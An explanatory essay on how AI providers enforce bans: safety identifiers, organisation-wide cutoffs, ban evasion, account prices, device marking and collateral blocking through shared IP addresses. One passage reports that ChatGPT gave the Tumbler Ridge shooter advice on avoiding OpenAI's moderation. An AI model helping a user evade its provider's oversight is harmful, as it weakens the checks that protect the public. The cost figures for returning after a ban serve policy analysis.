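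Large customers are almost certain to have some users who misuse the model. If one student in 10,000 is looking for dangerous chemistry, a company with 100 students has a 1% chance of having one. With 10,000 students the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is nearly 100%. A threshold based on the number of risky requests would eventually catch every large customer. A threshold based on the share of requests that are risky avoids that, but can miss one determined student among 100,000 others. OpenAI doesn't publish which kind it uses.

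Safety identifiers largely remove this dilemma because they let OpenAI count each end user's requests separately. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them for any product in which individuals interact with a model, but doesn't require them. A customer that sends none accepts the risk that all its users will lose access because of one.

With an identifier in place, OpenAI can delay its answer to a user it finds suspicious while it runs further checks, before resorting to a block. It then either releases the answer or stops the request. Customers can have warnings and deactivation notices about particular identifiers sent to their own investigators, who can look up which student an identifier belongs to.

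OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier, so one blocked by mistake stays blocked. The tutoring company could restore a wrongly blocked student's access by issuing a new identifier, but OpenAI also expects its customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it couldn't tell a corrected mistake from an evaded block. Unless OpenAI adds a way to reverse blocks, a company that is sure a student was wrongly blocked has to choose between following OpenAI's instruction and treating the student fairly.

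The customer determines how stable an identifier is. For visitors who haven't logged in, a customer can send a session ID instead of a hashed email address. A block on a session ID applies only to that session, so it is about as easy to escape as a refusal in one chat. Identifiers also don't carry over automatically between OpenAI's APIs. If the tutoring app uses one API for text and another for live speech, it has to send the same identifier to both, or OpenAI will treat one student as two.

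The practice has spread beyond OpenAI. Vercel, which runs a gateway that lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection, forwards identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, the gateway sends the same code if it has to switch a request to another provider. So if OpenAI is unavailable and Claude answers the student, Anthropic receives the code too. Each company would still have to notice the student's behaviour for itself, so a block at one wouldn't automatically apply at the others.

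The arrangement also depends on the customer's honesty. A dishonest business could send a new identifier with every request, making one heavy misuser look like thousands of curious people. OpenAI therefore has to keep the option of cutting off the organisation, and it warns that repeated violations can still result in a cutoff even when a customer uses identifiers.

Another argument for collective sanctions is that the threat of losing access gives the party that knows most about the users a reason to act on that knowledge. The tutoring company knows its students' names, takes their payments and can ring their parents, while OpenAI sees only a code. OpenAI recommends that its customers require users to register, and says that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces the risk further. The drawback is that harmless students may have to identify themselves to a homework app because a classmate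 might misuse it.

Anthropic also bases its warnings to business API customers on how much violating behaviour it finds across the entire account, so a large customer can receive a warning even if no single end user has done much wrong.

### Different rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI usually gives a customer seven days before cutting off its access over suspicious biology requests, but when it cuts off access over suspicious cybersecurity requests, the suspension lasts seven days.

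| | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Customer without safety identifiers | Whole organisation loses access if risky requests continue past the deadline | Whole organisation may lose access temporarily once activity passes a threshold |
| Customer with safety identifiers | OpenAI blocks the one identifier, with no way to unblock it | OpenAI may suspend the one user, after human review and warnings |
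| Way back | OpenAI describes none for a blocked identifier | The block ends after seven days, or sooner if support agrees |

The milder cybersecurity rule makes sense because much honest security work looks suspicious and OpenAI is still calibrating its systems. Far fewer people have an innocent reason to keep asking for help with a dangerous pathogen, though some do, and OpenAI runs a special access programme for life scientists. A permanent block still seems harsh for a biologist who works through another company's app and isn't in that programme.

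Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, which means OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. For these customers, OpenAI blocks individual requests in addition to applying its usual thresholds, probably because reviewers can't go back to a conversation that wasn't stored, so the company has to act while it is processing the request. An error can arrive after the model has sent part of its answer, which may leave the user with a half-written program. A hospital or bank that chose this arrangement to protect its clients may therefore see more interruptions than a customer that lets OpenAI keep its data.

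### Companies that have lost access

The best-documented cases of whole companies losing access involve something the company itself did. In January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the American presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a toy maker whose talking teddy bear had discussed sexual topics and told testers from the consumer group PIRG where to find knives and matches. The problem was the product rather than misuse by an end user, so blocking one user's identifier would have achieved nothing.

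Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Wired reported that OpenAI's staff had been using Claude's programming tools before the launch of GPT-5, and that Anthropic regarded this as a breach of its terms, which forbid customers from building competing services. A sanction on a whole organisation can still exempt particular uses, and in this case Anthropic said it would continue to allow OpenAI access for safety tests and comparisons between models.

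Cases in which innocent colleagues lost access because of one person's behaviour are much harder to document. 新智元 quotes an anonymous programmer whose team had used Claude to restructure its software and built up two weeks of work in more than a dozen projects. One Monday morning, the team was locked out. It submitted its business licence and an appeal, and received a standard rejection. Nobody has confirmed the story, and the programmer may not have known what a colleague had done.

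Anthropic's help page has instructions for employees whose own accounts are in good standing but whose organisation Anthropic has paused over "unusual activity", so such cases probably happen. When the employee logs in, they see the organisation listed as on hold and can request a review. They can't open the team's work, and may not know which colleague caused the pause.

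## How banned users come back

A ban disables an account, but the person who held it can usually open another. This is called ban evasion, and most services forbid it. Some bans, such as OpenAI's, can also cover later accounts, but this works only if the company recognises the user.

### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

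OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system flagged the killer's account, and reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. She then used a second account. OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. It then reported the account to the police.

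O'Leary doesn't explain how OpenAI used the name to find the second account, but presumably something in the account matched it. Searching for one known name after a crime is much easier than comparing every new account with every banned one, as the detection system had to do. A system that treated a matching name as proof would also lock out everyone who shares a name with a banned user.

In the letter, OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat offenders, prioritizing the most dangerous, and to periodically review its thresholds for flagging violence. It also promised to keep refining its criteria for police referrals, set up a direct contact for Canadian police, and point distressed users to local help. O'Leary didn't say what share of returning users OpenAI catches, so outsiders can't tell whether detection has improved.

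Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. Thirty people who were at the school during the shooting also sued on 2 September, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. On 21 September, British Columbia announced its own suit, filed in San Francisco. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's case centres on OpenAI's failure to notify the police. No court has yet tested the allegations.

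OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims because it thinks they belong in British Columbia. It also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the second argument weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. In the meantime, the judge had refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered the release on 8 December of court documents quoting them, with narrow redactions for material such as weapons advice.

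The reported claims in these suits are mostly about the police and about how ChatGPT responded, and don't include a specific demand to keep banned users out. But the plaintiffs' lawyers say, in a statement quoted by Digital Journal, that OpenAI tells users who don't want to wait that they can immediately open a new account with a different email address. That advice would be harmless for people who had closed their own accounts, but hard to defend if OpenAI gave it to people it had banned.

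In a separate case, the plaintiff does ask a court to stop a user from returning. She says her former boyfriend stalked her for months and used ChatGPT to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), she asked the court to order OpenAI to cut him off, ensure that he creates no new accounts, and tell her if he tries to use ChatGPT. OpenAI can easily disable an account it knows about, but ensuring that he never opens another would be much harder and might require checking every new user's identity.

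### What the ban did and didn't do

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a banned user can return and go unnoticed for months, but not how often this happens, because people who give up after a ban don't make the news.

OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The reported figures don't separate her two accounts or cover what ChatGPT did answer. The magazine Mother Jones has reported that it gave her advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation.

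According to the filing, she received a run of safer answers after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in autumn 2025. She must have been using an account opened after the ban by then. She wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If that is right, the change in the answers did more to drive her away from ChatGPT than the ban had. But OpenAI has an obvious interest in presenting events this way, and someone can leave ChatGPT without abandoning a plan.

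Whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025 is a separate question from whether the ban worked, because the police could have visited her home and a ban could only take away a chatbot. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended a referral and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, and O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria.

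If OpenAI had linked the second account to the banned user, its staff could have read the new conversations alongside the old ones and reconsidered a referral. Finding returning users therefore has some value even when a company can't keep them out for good.

### How quickly people return to Wikipedia

The best data on ban evasion comes from Wikipedia, where edits are public and moderators record which accounts they traced to the same person or organisation. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) uses these records to identify 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened a new account and Wikipedia banned the new account too.

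Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the ban, although some people waited far longer.

| | Banned account | Replacement account |
|---|---|---|
| Median time active | About 18 days | 3.5 days |
| Median number of edits | 15 | 6 |

Most replacement accounts didn't last as long as the original, but 31.8% lasted longer. Replacements also edited at roughly twice the daily rate, with six edits in three and a half days compared with 15 in 18 days for the originals. Many people came back repeatedly. The records contain 32,661 returns in all, or nearly four for each of the 8,551.

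Evaders were more patient than other banned users from the start. The malicious users who didn't return had been active for a median of four hours and made three edits, and they swore more than evaders did. A ban seems to stop casual vandals much more easily than people with a long-term aim. If the same is true of chatbots, the people who return will tend to be the ones a company most wants to keep out.

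These figures cover only evaders whom Wikipedia caught and banned again. They don't show what share of banned users return, and they leave out anyone who came back and behaved well. They also leave out people who were never caught, so the typical replacement account probably lasts longer than three and a half days.

There is less evidence from discussion sites. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that its moderators identify only 10% of ban evaders. Reddit must have had its own way of counting evaders, and any that both it and its moderators missed would make the true share lower. Not every duplicate account is a sign of evasion. In *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of discussion sites, Srijan Kumar and colleagues found that some people openly run several accounts. Chatbot users may likewise keep one account for work and another for home.

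### Spotting a returning user

Niverthi and colleagues also trained software to recognise returning users from their behaviour, without using private information such as network addresses. After three edits per account, the software rated a randomly chosen returning user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary newcomer 85% of the time.

A detector with that score might catch about 60% of returning users while flagging 10% of ordinary newcomers. If one in 1,000 new accounts belongs to a banned user, a million new accounts include 1,000 returning users. The detector would catch 600 of them and also flag 99,900 ordinary newcomers, so only about 0.6% of its flags would be correct.

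The software did much better at finding the earlier account of a known evader, nearly always ranking it first among the candidates. Behaviour may therefore be more useful for confirming a suspicion than for screening everyone who signs up.

Looking for ban evaders by comparing accounts' activity would be more intrusive on a chatbot than on Wikipedia. An evader's two Wikipedia accounts overlapped much more in the pages they edited than unrelated accounts did, and anyone can look up those pages. An AI company would have to compare new users' private conversations with those of people it has banned. In that comparison, a nurse who asks about overdoses might well resemble a banned poisoner more than she resembles the average user.

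### What another account costs

A Wikipedia account is free. Many commercial services try to make accounts harder to get by texting new users a one-time code, but people can buy these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduces an index, run from the University of Cambridge, that tracks the daily price of verifications for more than 500 platforms and in 197 countries.

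The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025) puts the average price of a verification at 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, and 12 cents for Amazon. Verifications for WhatsApp and Telegram cost more because other users can see the phone number.

A verification isn't always enough to get a working account. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports a comparison in which Facebook blocked newly created fake accounts entirely, despite having one of the lowest prices in the index, while Bluesky had no barriers. The 8 cents is therefore a minimum, and the price of a working account depends on what the platform does after verification.

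None of these prices is for an AI service. Returning to an AI service after a ban may cost less if it requires only an email address, and will cost more if it requires a paid subscription.

### Why free accounts make newcomers suspect

Accounts that are easy to replace also hurt honest users. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained why in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a model in which strangers repeatedly meet and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. People can refuse to cooperate with a known cheat if everyone keeps the same name, but if new names are free, the cheat takes another and looks like any other newcomer.

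Cooperation can still survive if established members treat newcomers badly until they have earned some trust. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". They proved that in a large group where people can change names and sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

A simplified version works for AI accounts. Let g be what a user gains from misuse before a ban, c the cost of another account, and d what the user loses from restrictions on new accounts. Misusing the service and coming back is worthwhile if

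g > c + d.

If accounts are free, the restrictions on new accounts have to cost a newcomer more than the misuse is worth. For example, a company might give new accounts low limits and cautious answers for a month. To deter someone who stands to gain $20, those restrictions must cost that person more than $20. If they cost everyone about the same and a million honest people join, the honest newcomers together lose more than $20 million.

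Charging for an account raises c and lets the company treat newcomers better. But Friedman and Resnick point out that an entry fee excludes people who would gain little from joining, and it would also exclude some who can't afford it. They suggest also giving each person one free pseudonym that can't be replaced, which would need a way to make sure nobody gets two.

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why it is difficult to stop one party from posing as many in a computer network with no central authority to vouch for identities. One defence is to make every participant pass a test that uses up resources, such as computing time, but Douceur showed that this limits a party only in proportion to its resources. If the test is easy enough for the weakest honest participant, a party with 1,000 times the resources can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests don't all happen at the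 same time, a party can reuse its resources and pass as any number of participants.

An AI company controls its accounts centrally, but if it can't check who is behind them, a banned user can open new ones. A sign-up test has to be easy enough for a pensioner with an old phone, and because people sign up one at a time, the same person can pass it again for each new account. A recurring charge is a better limit than a single test because the user has to go on paying for every account they keep.

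### Eleven accounts for one answer

How much a ban deters someone depends on how many accounts they expect to need. If a model refuses 97% of requests for a dangerous answer and users are banned after three refusals, a user has about a 9% chance of getting the answer from each account. If each account costs c and has a chance q of yielding the answer, the expected cost of an answer is c ÷ q. At 9%, a user needs about 11 accounts on average, so the deterrent is about 11 times the price of one account. About one in ten users would need more than 25 accounts.

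The table shows how the cost changes with the price of an account and the model's refusal rate. The example prices range from the cheapest verification to a $20 monthly subscription.

| Cost of one account | Model refuses 97% (about 11 accounts) | Model refuses 99% (about 34 accounts) | Model refuses 99.9% (about 334 accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | $0.92 | $2.69 | $27 |
| $1 | $11 | $34 | $334 |
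| $20 | $229 | $673 | About $6,700 |

When an account costs 8 cents, banning adds less than a dollar to the price of one dangerous answer. How reliably the model refuses matters as much as the price of an account. Raising the refusal rate from 97% to 99.9% makes a dangerous answer about 29 times as expensive, and it doesn't affect harmless users if the additional refusals apply only to dangerous requests.

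Banning people sooner is a much worse way to raise the cost. If the company banned an account at the first refusal, a user would need about 33 accounts, costing $2.67 at 8 cents each. But for a harmless user who has 40 chats a month, with 1% wrongly refused, the monthly risk of a ban would rise from 0.75% to 33%.

Recognising returning users also raises their expected cost. If the company blocks a share s of replacement accounts before they get an answer, it becomes c ÷ (q × (1 − s)). Blocking 10%, the share of evaders that Reddit's moderators identify, raises the cost by only a ninth. Blocking 90% raises it tenfold, but at 8 cents per account that is still only about $9.

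The calculation leaves out time and effort. If each account takes ten minutes to set up, setting up 11 takes nearly two hours, which will put off many people more than 92 cents would. The calculation also ignores what the user loses with the old account. Someone with three years of chats and a half-finished project has much more reason to avoid a ban than someone who opened an account yesterday to misuse it. Bans therefore work best as a deterrent for established users, who are also hurt most when a ban is a mistake.

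Professional misusers can pay for many accounts. The three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's abilities used about 24,000 in total. Even at $20 each, these would have cost $480,000, which a company that builds its own models can afford.

Governments also have the resources to come back after a ban. *PRC-linked abuse* (OpenAI, 2025) describes bans on users apparently linked to Chinese government entities, including one who may have been connecting from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them returned, but someone who has already got past a country restriction is unlikely to give up because one account was closed. Stop News, an influence operation of Russian origin, did return after OpenAI disrupted it in 2024, and OpenAI reported further bans in October 2025.

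These reports can't show how often banned groups come back. A company can report a return only if it recognises the group, and groups that change their behaviour are harder to recognise.

### Resold and stolen access

Some banned users don't need an account of their own. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

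Resale spreads the cost of a ban across the reseller's customers. If a reseller serves 100 customers through an account that costs $20 to replace, each ban costs 20 cents per customer. The AI company also sees all 100 people's requests under one login, so it can't easily tell which of them is dangerous. Some of the others may be harmless users in countries where the service isn't available.

Stolen accounts are worse, because the ban falls on the victim. In 2023, the security company Group-IB reported finding saved ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in data traded by criminals. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that a group had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services and had sold that access to others. Anyone who bought it could misuse a model under the name of an innocent business.

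After a protective suspension, the company should restore the owner's access and remove any strikes the thief incurred. A permanent ban would stop the thief only until they bought another login, while the owner would lose their work. Banning the person named on the account from all the company's services would be a more serious mistake, because it would shut the victim out of every service without affecting the thief.

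### Moving to another model

A banned user can also go to another company's service. They can also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are available to anyone, and run it on their own computer without an account. Nobody can ban them from it, and they can alter it to refuse less.

Displacement, where banned users switch to another model, limits how much a ban can deter misuse. Suppose a fraudster can make $1,000 a month with a company's model and $900 with an open-weight one. If returning after a ban costs less than $100 a month, the fraudster returns. If it costs more, they switch and lose $100 a month. Widening the ban from the account to the device or the person could raise that cost to $10,000 a month, but the fraudster would still lose only $100, and honest users would lose money, privacy or effort.

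A ban can achieve more when the alternatives are much worse. Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so losing access to a leading model may matter a great deal for the most difficult cyberattacks or biological work. But a ban that protects against something this year may be nearly useless once an open-weight model can do the same thing.

There is some evidence from social platforms that many people won't bother to switch. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that after Reddit closed two hateful communities in 2015, many of their members stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech. But people banned from Twitter who moved to Gab, a smaller network with looser rules, became more active there, according to a study that Niverthi and colleagues cite. They also lost much of their audience, a drawback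 that chatbot users don't face when they move.

Switching also removes the first company's oversight. The Tumbler Ridge shooter said she would use another AI model, and if she did, OpenAI could not have seen those conversations even if it had found her second account. Another company might have flagged them, but if she had run an open-weight model on her own computer, no company could have seen them and called the police.

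## Devices and network addresses

A banned user who opens a new account often uses the same phone and home connection. If the company recognises either, it can link the new account to the banned one or block everyone who uses that phone or connection.

### How a service recognises a device

A website can store a cookie, a small file, in the user's browser and look for it on the next visit, but the user can delete it. A site can also take a browser fingerprint, which needs no stored file, by collecting details that the browser reveals anyway, such as its version, the screen size, the time zone and small differences in how it draws graphics. Each detail is common, but the combination may be rare enough to pick out one machine.

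Estimates of how many browsers have a unique fingerprint vary widely. In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley found that 83.6% of 470,161 browsers had a fingerprint that no other browser in the sample shared. But the sample came from visitors to a test page run by a digital rights group, who were hardly typical web users. For *Hiding in the Crowd* (2018), Alejandro Gómez-Boix, Pierre Laperdrix and Benoit Baudry collected about two million fingerprints from a popular French website. Only 33.6% of them were unique, and the share among phones was 18.5%.

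Fingerprints also change when software updates. In 2018, Antoine Vastel and colleagues built a system to follow browsers through such changes, and it could track one for 54 days on average. A ban based on a fingerprint would therefore tend to stop working within months. Until then, it could also block other people, since thirty identical laptops in a school may all have the same fingerprint.

An IP address is a number that shows where on the internet to send a reply. Every request includes one, so the company gets it without asking. It identifies a connection, not a device, so the same phone has one address at home and another on the bus.

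A phone app can recognise a device more reliably, because the maker of the phone or its software can vouch for it.

### Two bits per iPhone

Apple created its DeviceCheck service for problems such as people reinstalling an app to claim a free offer twice. It lets a developer mark a device without learning which device it is.

An AI company that bans someone can record the ban against the iPhone they used, through the process described in Apple's *Accessing and modifying per-device data*. The company's app first requests a token from the phone, a short-lived code that contains encrypted information about the device. The app passes the token to the company's server, which sends it to Apple with a timestamp and a key that authenticates the developer. Apple identifies the device from the token and returns two true-or-false bits and the month the developer last changed them. To record the ban,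 the server sends a similar request with new values.

Apple stores the bits but leaves their meaning to the developer. A company might use the first for "banned user" and the second for "has had a free trial".

Two bits have four combinations, and a year has 12 months, so changes made within one year can sort devices into at most 48 groups. An app on 48 million phones would have a million in each group on average, too many to single anyone out. The company knows which account is logged in when it checks the bits, so it learns that this account is on a marked phone, but it can't tell from the bits which earlier account led to the mark.

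That protects privacy, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. If a user says the phone is second-hand, the company can see that it set the mark in March, but not which of its March bans the mark came from. The mark will probably still be there, since the bits survive deleting the app, resetting the phone and switching accounts, according to the security company Guardsquare (2025). According to Apple's *DCDevice*, the developer is responsible for deciding when to reset them, for example when someone sells the phone. But the developer doesn't learn about a sale from the exchange, so the new owner would have to find out about the mark and complain.

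Google's equivalent for Android, device recall, is still in beta. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* suggests using it to recognise devices involved in severe abuse or in repeatedly creating abusive accounts.

| | Apple's DeviceCheck | Google's device recall |
|---|---|---|
| Values per device | Two bits, four combinations | Three bits, eight combinations |
| Date the developer sees | Month of the last change | Month in which it set each bit |
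| After someone resets the phone | The bits remain | The bits remain |
| Expiry | None described | Three years after the last reading or change |
| Time to record a change | Not specified; the token is short-lived | Up to 14 days after the check |

Because of the 14-day limit, a company whose reviewers take three weeks to confirm a violation can't mark the phone until somebody opens the app on it again. Every reading of a mark also restarts its three-year expiry, so a second-hand buyer who keeps opening the app could keep the previous owner's mark from ever expiring. Google advises developers to consider ignoring or resetting old marks for this reason. It also forbids them to use device recall to track people.

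### Banned consoles and blocked schools

In November 2009, Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360 consoles from its online service. Press estimates of the number banned ranged from 600,000 to a million. The ban applied to the console rather than the account, so the owner could still sign in on another console. Banned consoles soon turned up for sale, and buyers who didn't know to ask about a ban ended up with consoles that couldn't play online.

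Social apps ban devices too. Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had disabled 705,000 drug-related accounts the previous year and blocked 565,000 devices linked to them. That is about four devices for every five accounts, so Snap routinely blocked devices, at least against drug dealing. The figures don't show how many dealers returned on other phones or how many blocked devices had a second user.

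Dating apps have a reason to ban more broadly, because a banned user may be dangerous to meet. A clause in Tinder's terms lets the company extend a ban to its affiliates' services but doesn't mention devices, as quoted in *Sift fraud abuse detection US* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much misuse device bans prevent. A company could measure this by marking the phones of a random half of the users it bans and comparing how many in each half it later catches again. The comparison would still miss anyone who returned on a different phone and stayed undetected.

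Wikipedia has long blocked IP addresses and is fairly cautious about it. When an administrator blocks an account, the software by default also blocks the last address the account used, but only for 24 hours. Blocks on schools often apply only to people who haven't logged in, so a pupil with an account can still edit. The caution is justified. At the end of 2006, an administrator blocked a single address that turned out to carry nearly all of Qatar's internet traffic, and for some hours people there couldn't edit without an account.

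### Hundreds of people behind one address

Qatar's arrangement was unusual then, but large-scale sharing is now common. IPv4, the older and still widespread kind of IP address, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries that hand them out ran short by the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by having many customers share one address, a practice called carrier-grade network address translation, or CGNAT. Customers don't choose it and usually don't know about it.

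The main study of its side effects comes from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed write that one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of people. They collected more than 200,000 addresses that showed signs of CGNAT, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and other relays, and nearly 900,000 that appeared to serve a single subscriber. They trained software to use patterns in web traffic to distinguish the three groups. On addresses it hadn't seen, the software matched the study's labels 98% of the time, but those labels were inferred from public records and network tests.

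Websites that use Cloudflare limited the rate of requests from CGNAT addresses, which many people share, three times as often as from other addresses. They did so even though bots sent an average of 7% of the requests from a CGNAT address, compared with 13.1% for the rest, and the medians were almost equal. The likely reason is that several hundred people sharing an address together exceed a limit that the site set for one person.

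The threefold difference is measured in addresses, so it understates the number of people affected, because each limit on a shared address can slow down hundreds of them. But a rate limit is much milder than a ban, and the study doesn't measure bans.

The burden also falls unevenly across regions. North American and European organisations got the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers elsewhere have to share each address among more users. Giotsas and Fayed found that much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT, and that African addresses tend to have the most users each.

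Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, and an AI company blocks every device or address that a harmful user has used. The group sizes in the table are invented.

| What the company blocks | People who use it | Chance that at least one is harmful | Other people blocked if one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family tablet | 4 | 0.04% | 3 |
| Library computer | 300 | 3% | 299 |
| Shared mobile address | 2,000 | 18% | 1,999 |

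A harmless person behind the shared address would be hundreds of times as likely to lose access as one in the family, only because of how their provider assigns addresses. Library computers raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because many of their users have no computer of their own.

Banning a device that a family shares affects few people, but it can hurt a bystander more than the person who caused the ban. If a teenager gets the tablet banned, the teenager may still have a phone, while a younger sister who did her homework on the tablet has no other device.

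### Disconnecting the subscriber

Internet providers faced the same question earlier, over pirated music. US law shields a provider from some copyright claims if it has a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". But the provider knows only which subscriber pays for the connection, not who used it.

Sony and other music companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, each naming a network address where their contractor had detected illegal sharing. Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, then cut off access until the subscriber responded or, at a later stage, until they phoned and heard a warning. After 13 notices, Cox could end the subscriber's service. In that period it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds of thousands for not paying. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

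In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court reversed the judgment against Cox on 25 March. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough. On 6 April, the Court also threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a Texas provider, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026).

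Insurance Journal's *US Supreme Court Backs Cox in Fight Over Pirated Music* (2026) quotes Cox's warning that Sony's position could cut off "entire households, coffee shops, hospitals, universities" because of one unidentified person. The Court noted that many people can share a network address, but it decided the case on intent. The ruling therefore removes much of the legal pressure on providers to disconnect a household over one member's downloads, but doesn't forbid them to do so. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought it left providers little reason to keep terminating repeat infringers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

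Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the infringement reported to it. The figure has the same weaknesses as YouTube's and Meta's, but if it is even roughly right, Cox almost never needed to disconnect subscribers.

France tried making subscribers responsible for securing their internet connections. In 2012, a French court fined a man €150 over songs his wife, whom he was divorcing, said she had downloaded. The following year, the government abolished disconnection as a penalty for failing to secure a connection.

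An AI company has a weaker excuse than Cox would have had for punishing everyone on a connection, because the company can see the account and the conversation. The best argument for punishing everyone is that the subscriber can put pressure on whoever is responsible, but a warning to the account holder can achieve that too, without anyone else in the house losing anything.

### What AI companies do with device data

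OpenAI may keep data from banned accounts to protect its services. If that data includes device identifiers and IP addresses, OpenAI could compare a new account's device with a banned account's. Its help page on deactivated accounts doesn't mention bans on devices or addresses.

OpenAI uses such signals to protect account holders. Its *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert* advises people who keep getting the alert to turn off any VPN and use one trusted device and network while they resolve the problem. It adds that sharing an account may trigger the alert. A family using one login on five devices can therefore resemble a case of account theft.

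Anthropic traced the 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies partly by correlating IP addresses and details attached to the requests, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company's privacy policy covers device identifiers, including "probabilistic" ones, which usually means calculated guesses that two visits came from the same device. A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that the version in force since July 2026 still lists enforcing the usage policy among the purposes for personal data. Anthropic's list of outside companies that handle its data includes Sift, which provides fraud and abuse detection.

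An IP address can also contribute to Anthropic's bans on accounts from unsupported countries. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location*, the company infers a user's country partly from the address, for purposes that include enforcing its terms, and users can't turn this off. But an address is poor evidence of where someone is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a group of banned accounts whose users connected through VPNs. OpenAI thought the users were probably in China, citing prompts in Simplified Chinese and vocabulary associated with the country's public security system.

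Both companies collect device and network data that could support sanctions, and Anthropic openly uses some of it to link accounts. Neither company's published rules describe a ban on a device or an address. The companies may impose such bans without announcing them, and an affected user might see only a failed login.

### Using a marked phone to start a review

Device bans would make returning more expensive if they worked. In the earlier example, a dangerous answer cost 92 cents in replacement accounts at 8 cents each. If every account also needed its own $50 second-hand phone, the same answer would cost about $570. But DeviceCheck and device recall work only in apps, and people can also use ChatGPT and Claude in a browser. A company would have to close or restrict the browser version to get the full benefit, which would seriously inconvenience everyone else. A harmless person whose phone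 the company banned by mistake would also have to spend $50 on another one.

A mark on a phone is still useful evidence. Suppose again that one new account in 1,000 belongs to a banned user. Half of these returning users are on a marked phone, and so are 0.5% of ordinary newcomers, who bought the phone second-hand or share it with a banned relative. Among a million new accounts, 500 returning users and about 5,000 ordinary newcomers would be on marked phones. An automatic ban would shut out ten ordinary newcomers for each returning user it caught.

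The mark is useful, though, as a reason to look more closely at an account. About 9% of the accounts it picks out belong to returning users, compared with 0.6% for the behavioural test described earlier. If the company applied that test to the marked accounts and the two signals were independent, about 800 accounts would remain, of which 300 (38%) would belong to returning users and 500 to harmless newcomers. Reviewers could reasonably examine that many by hand. Apple likewise presents its device checks as information for an overall risk assessment, and accepts that they can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system.

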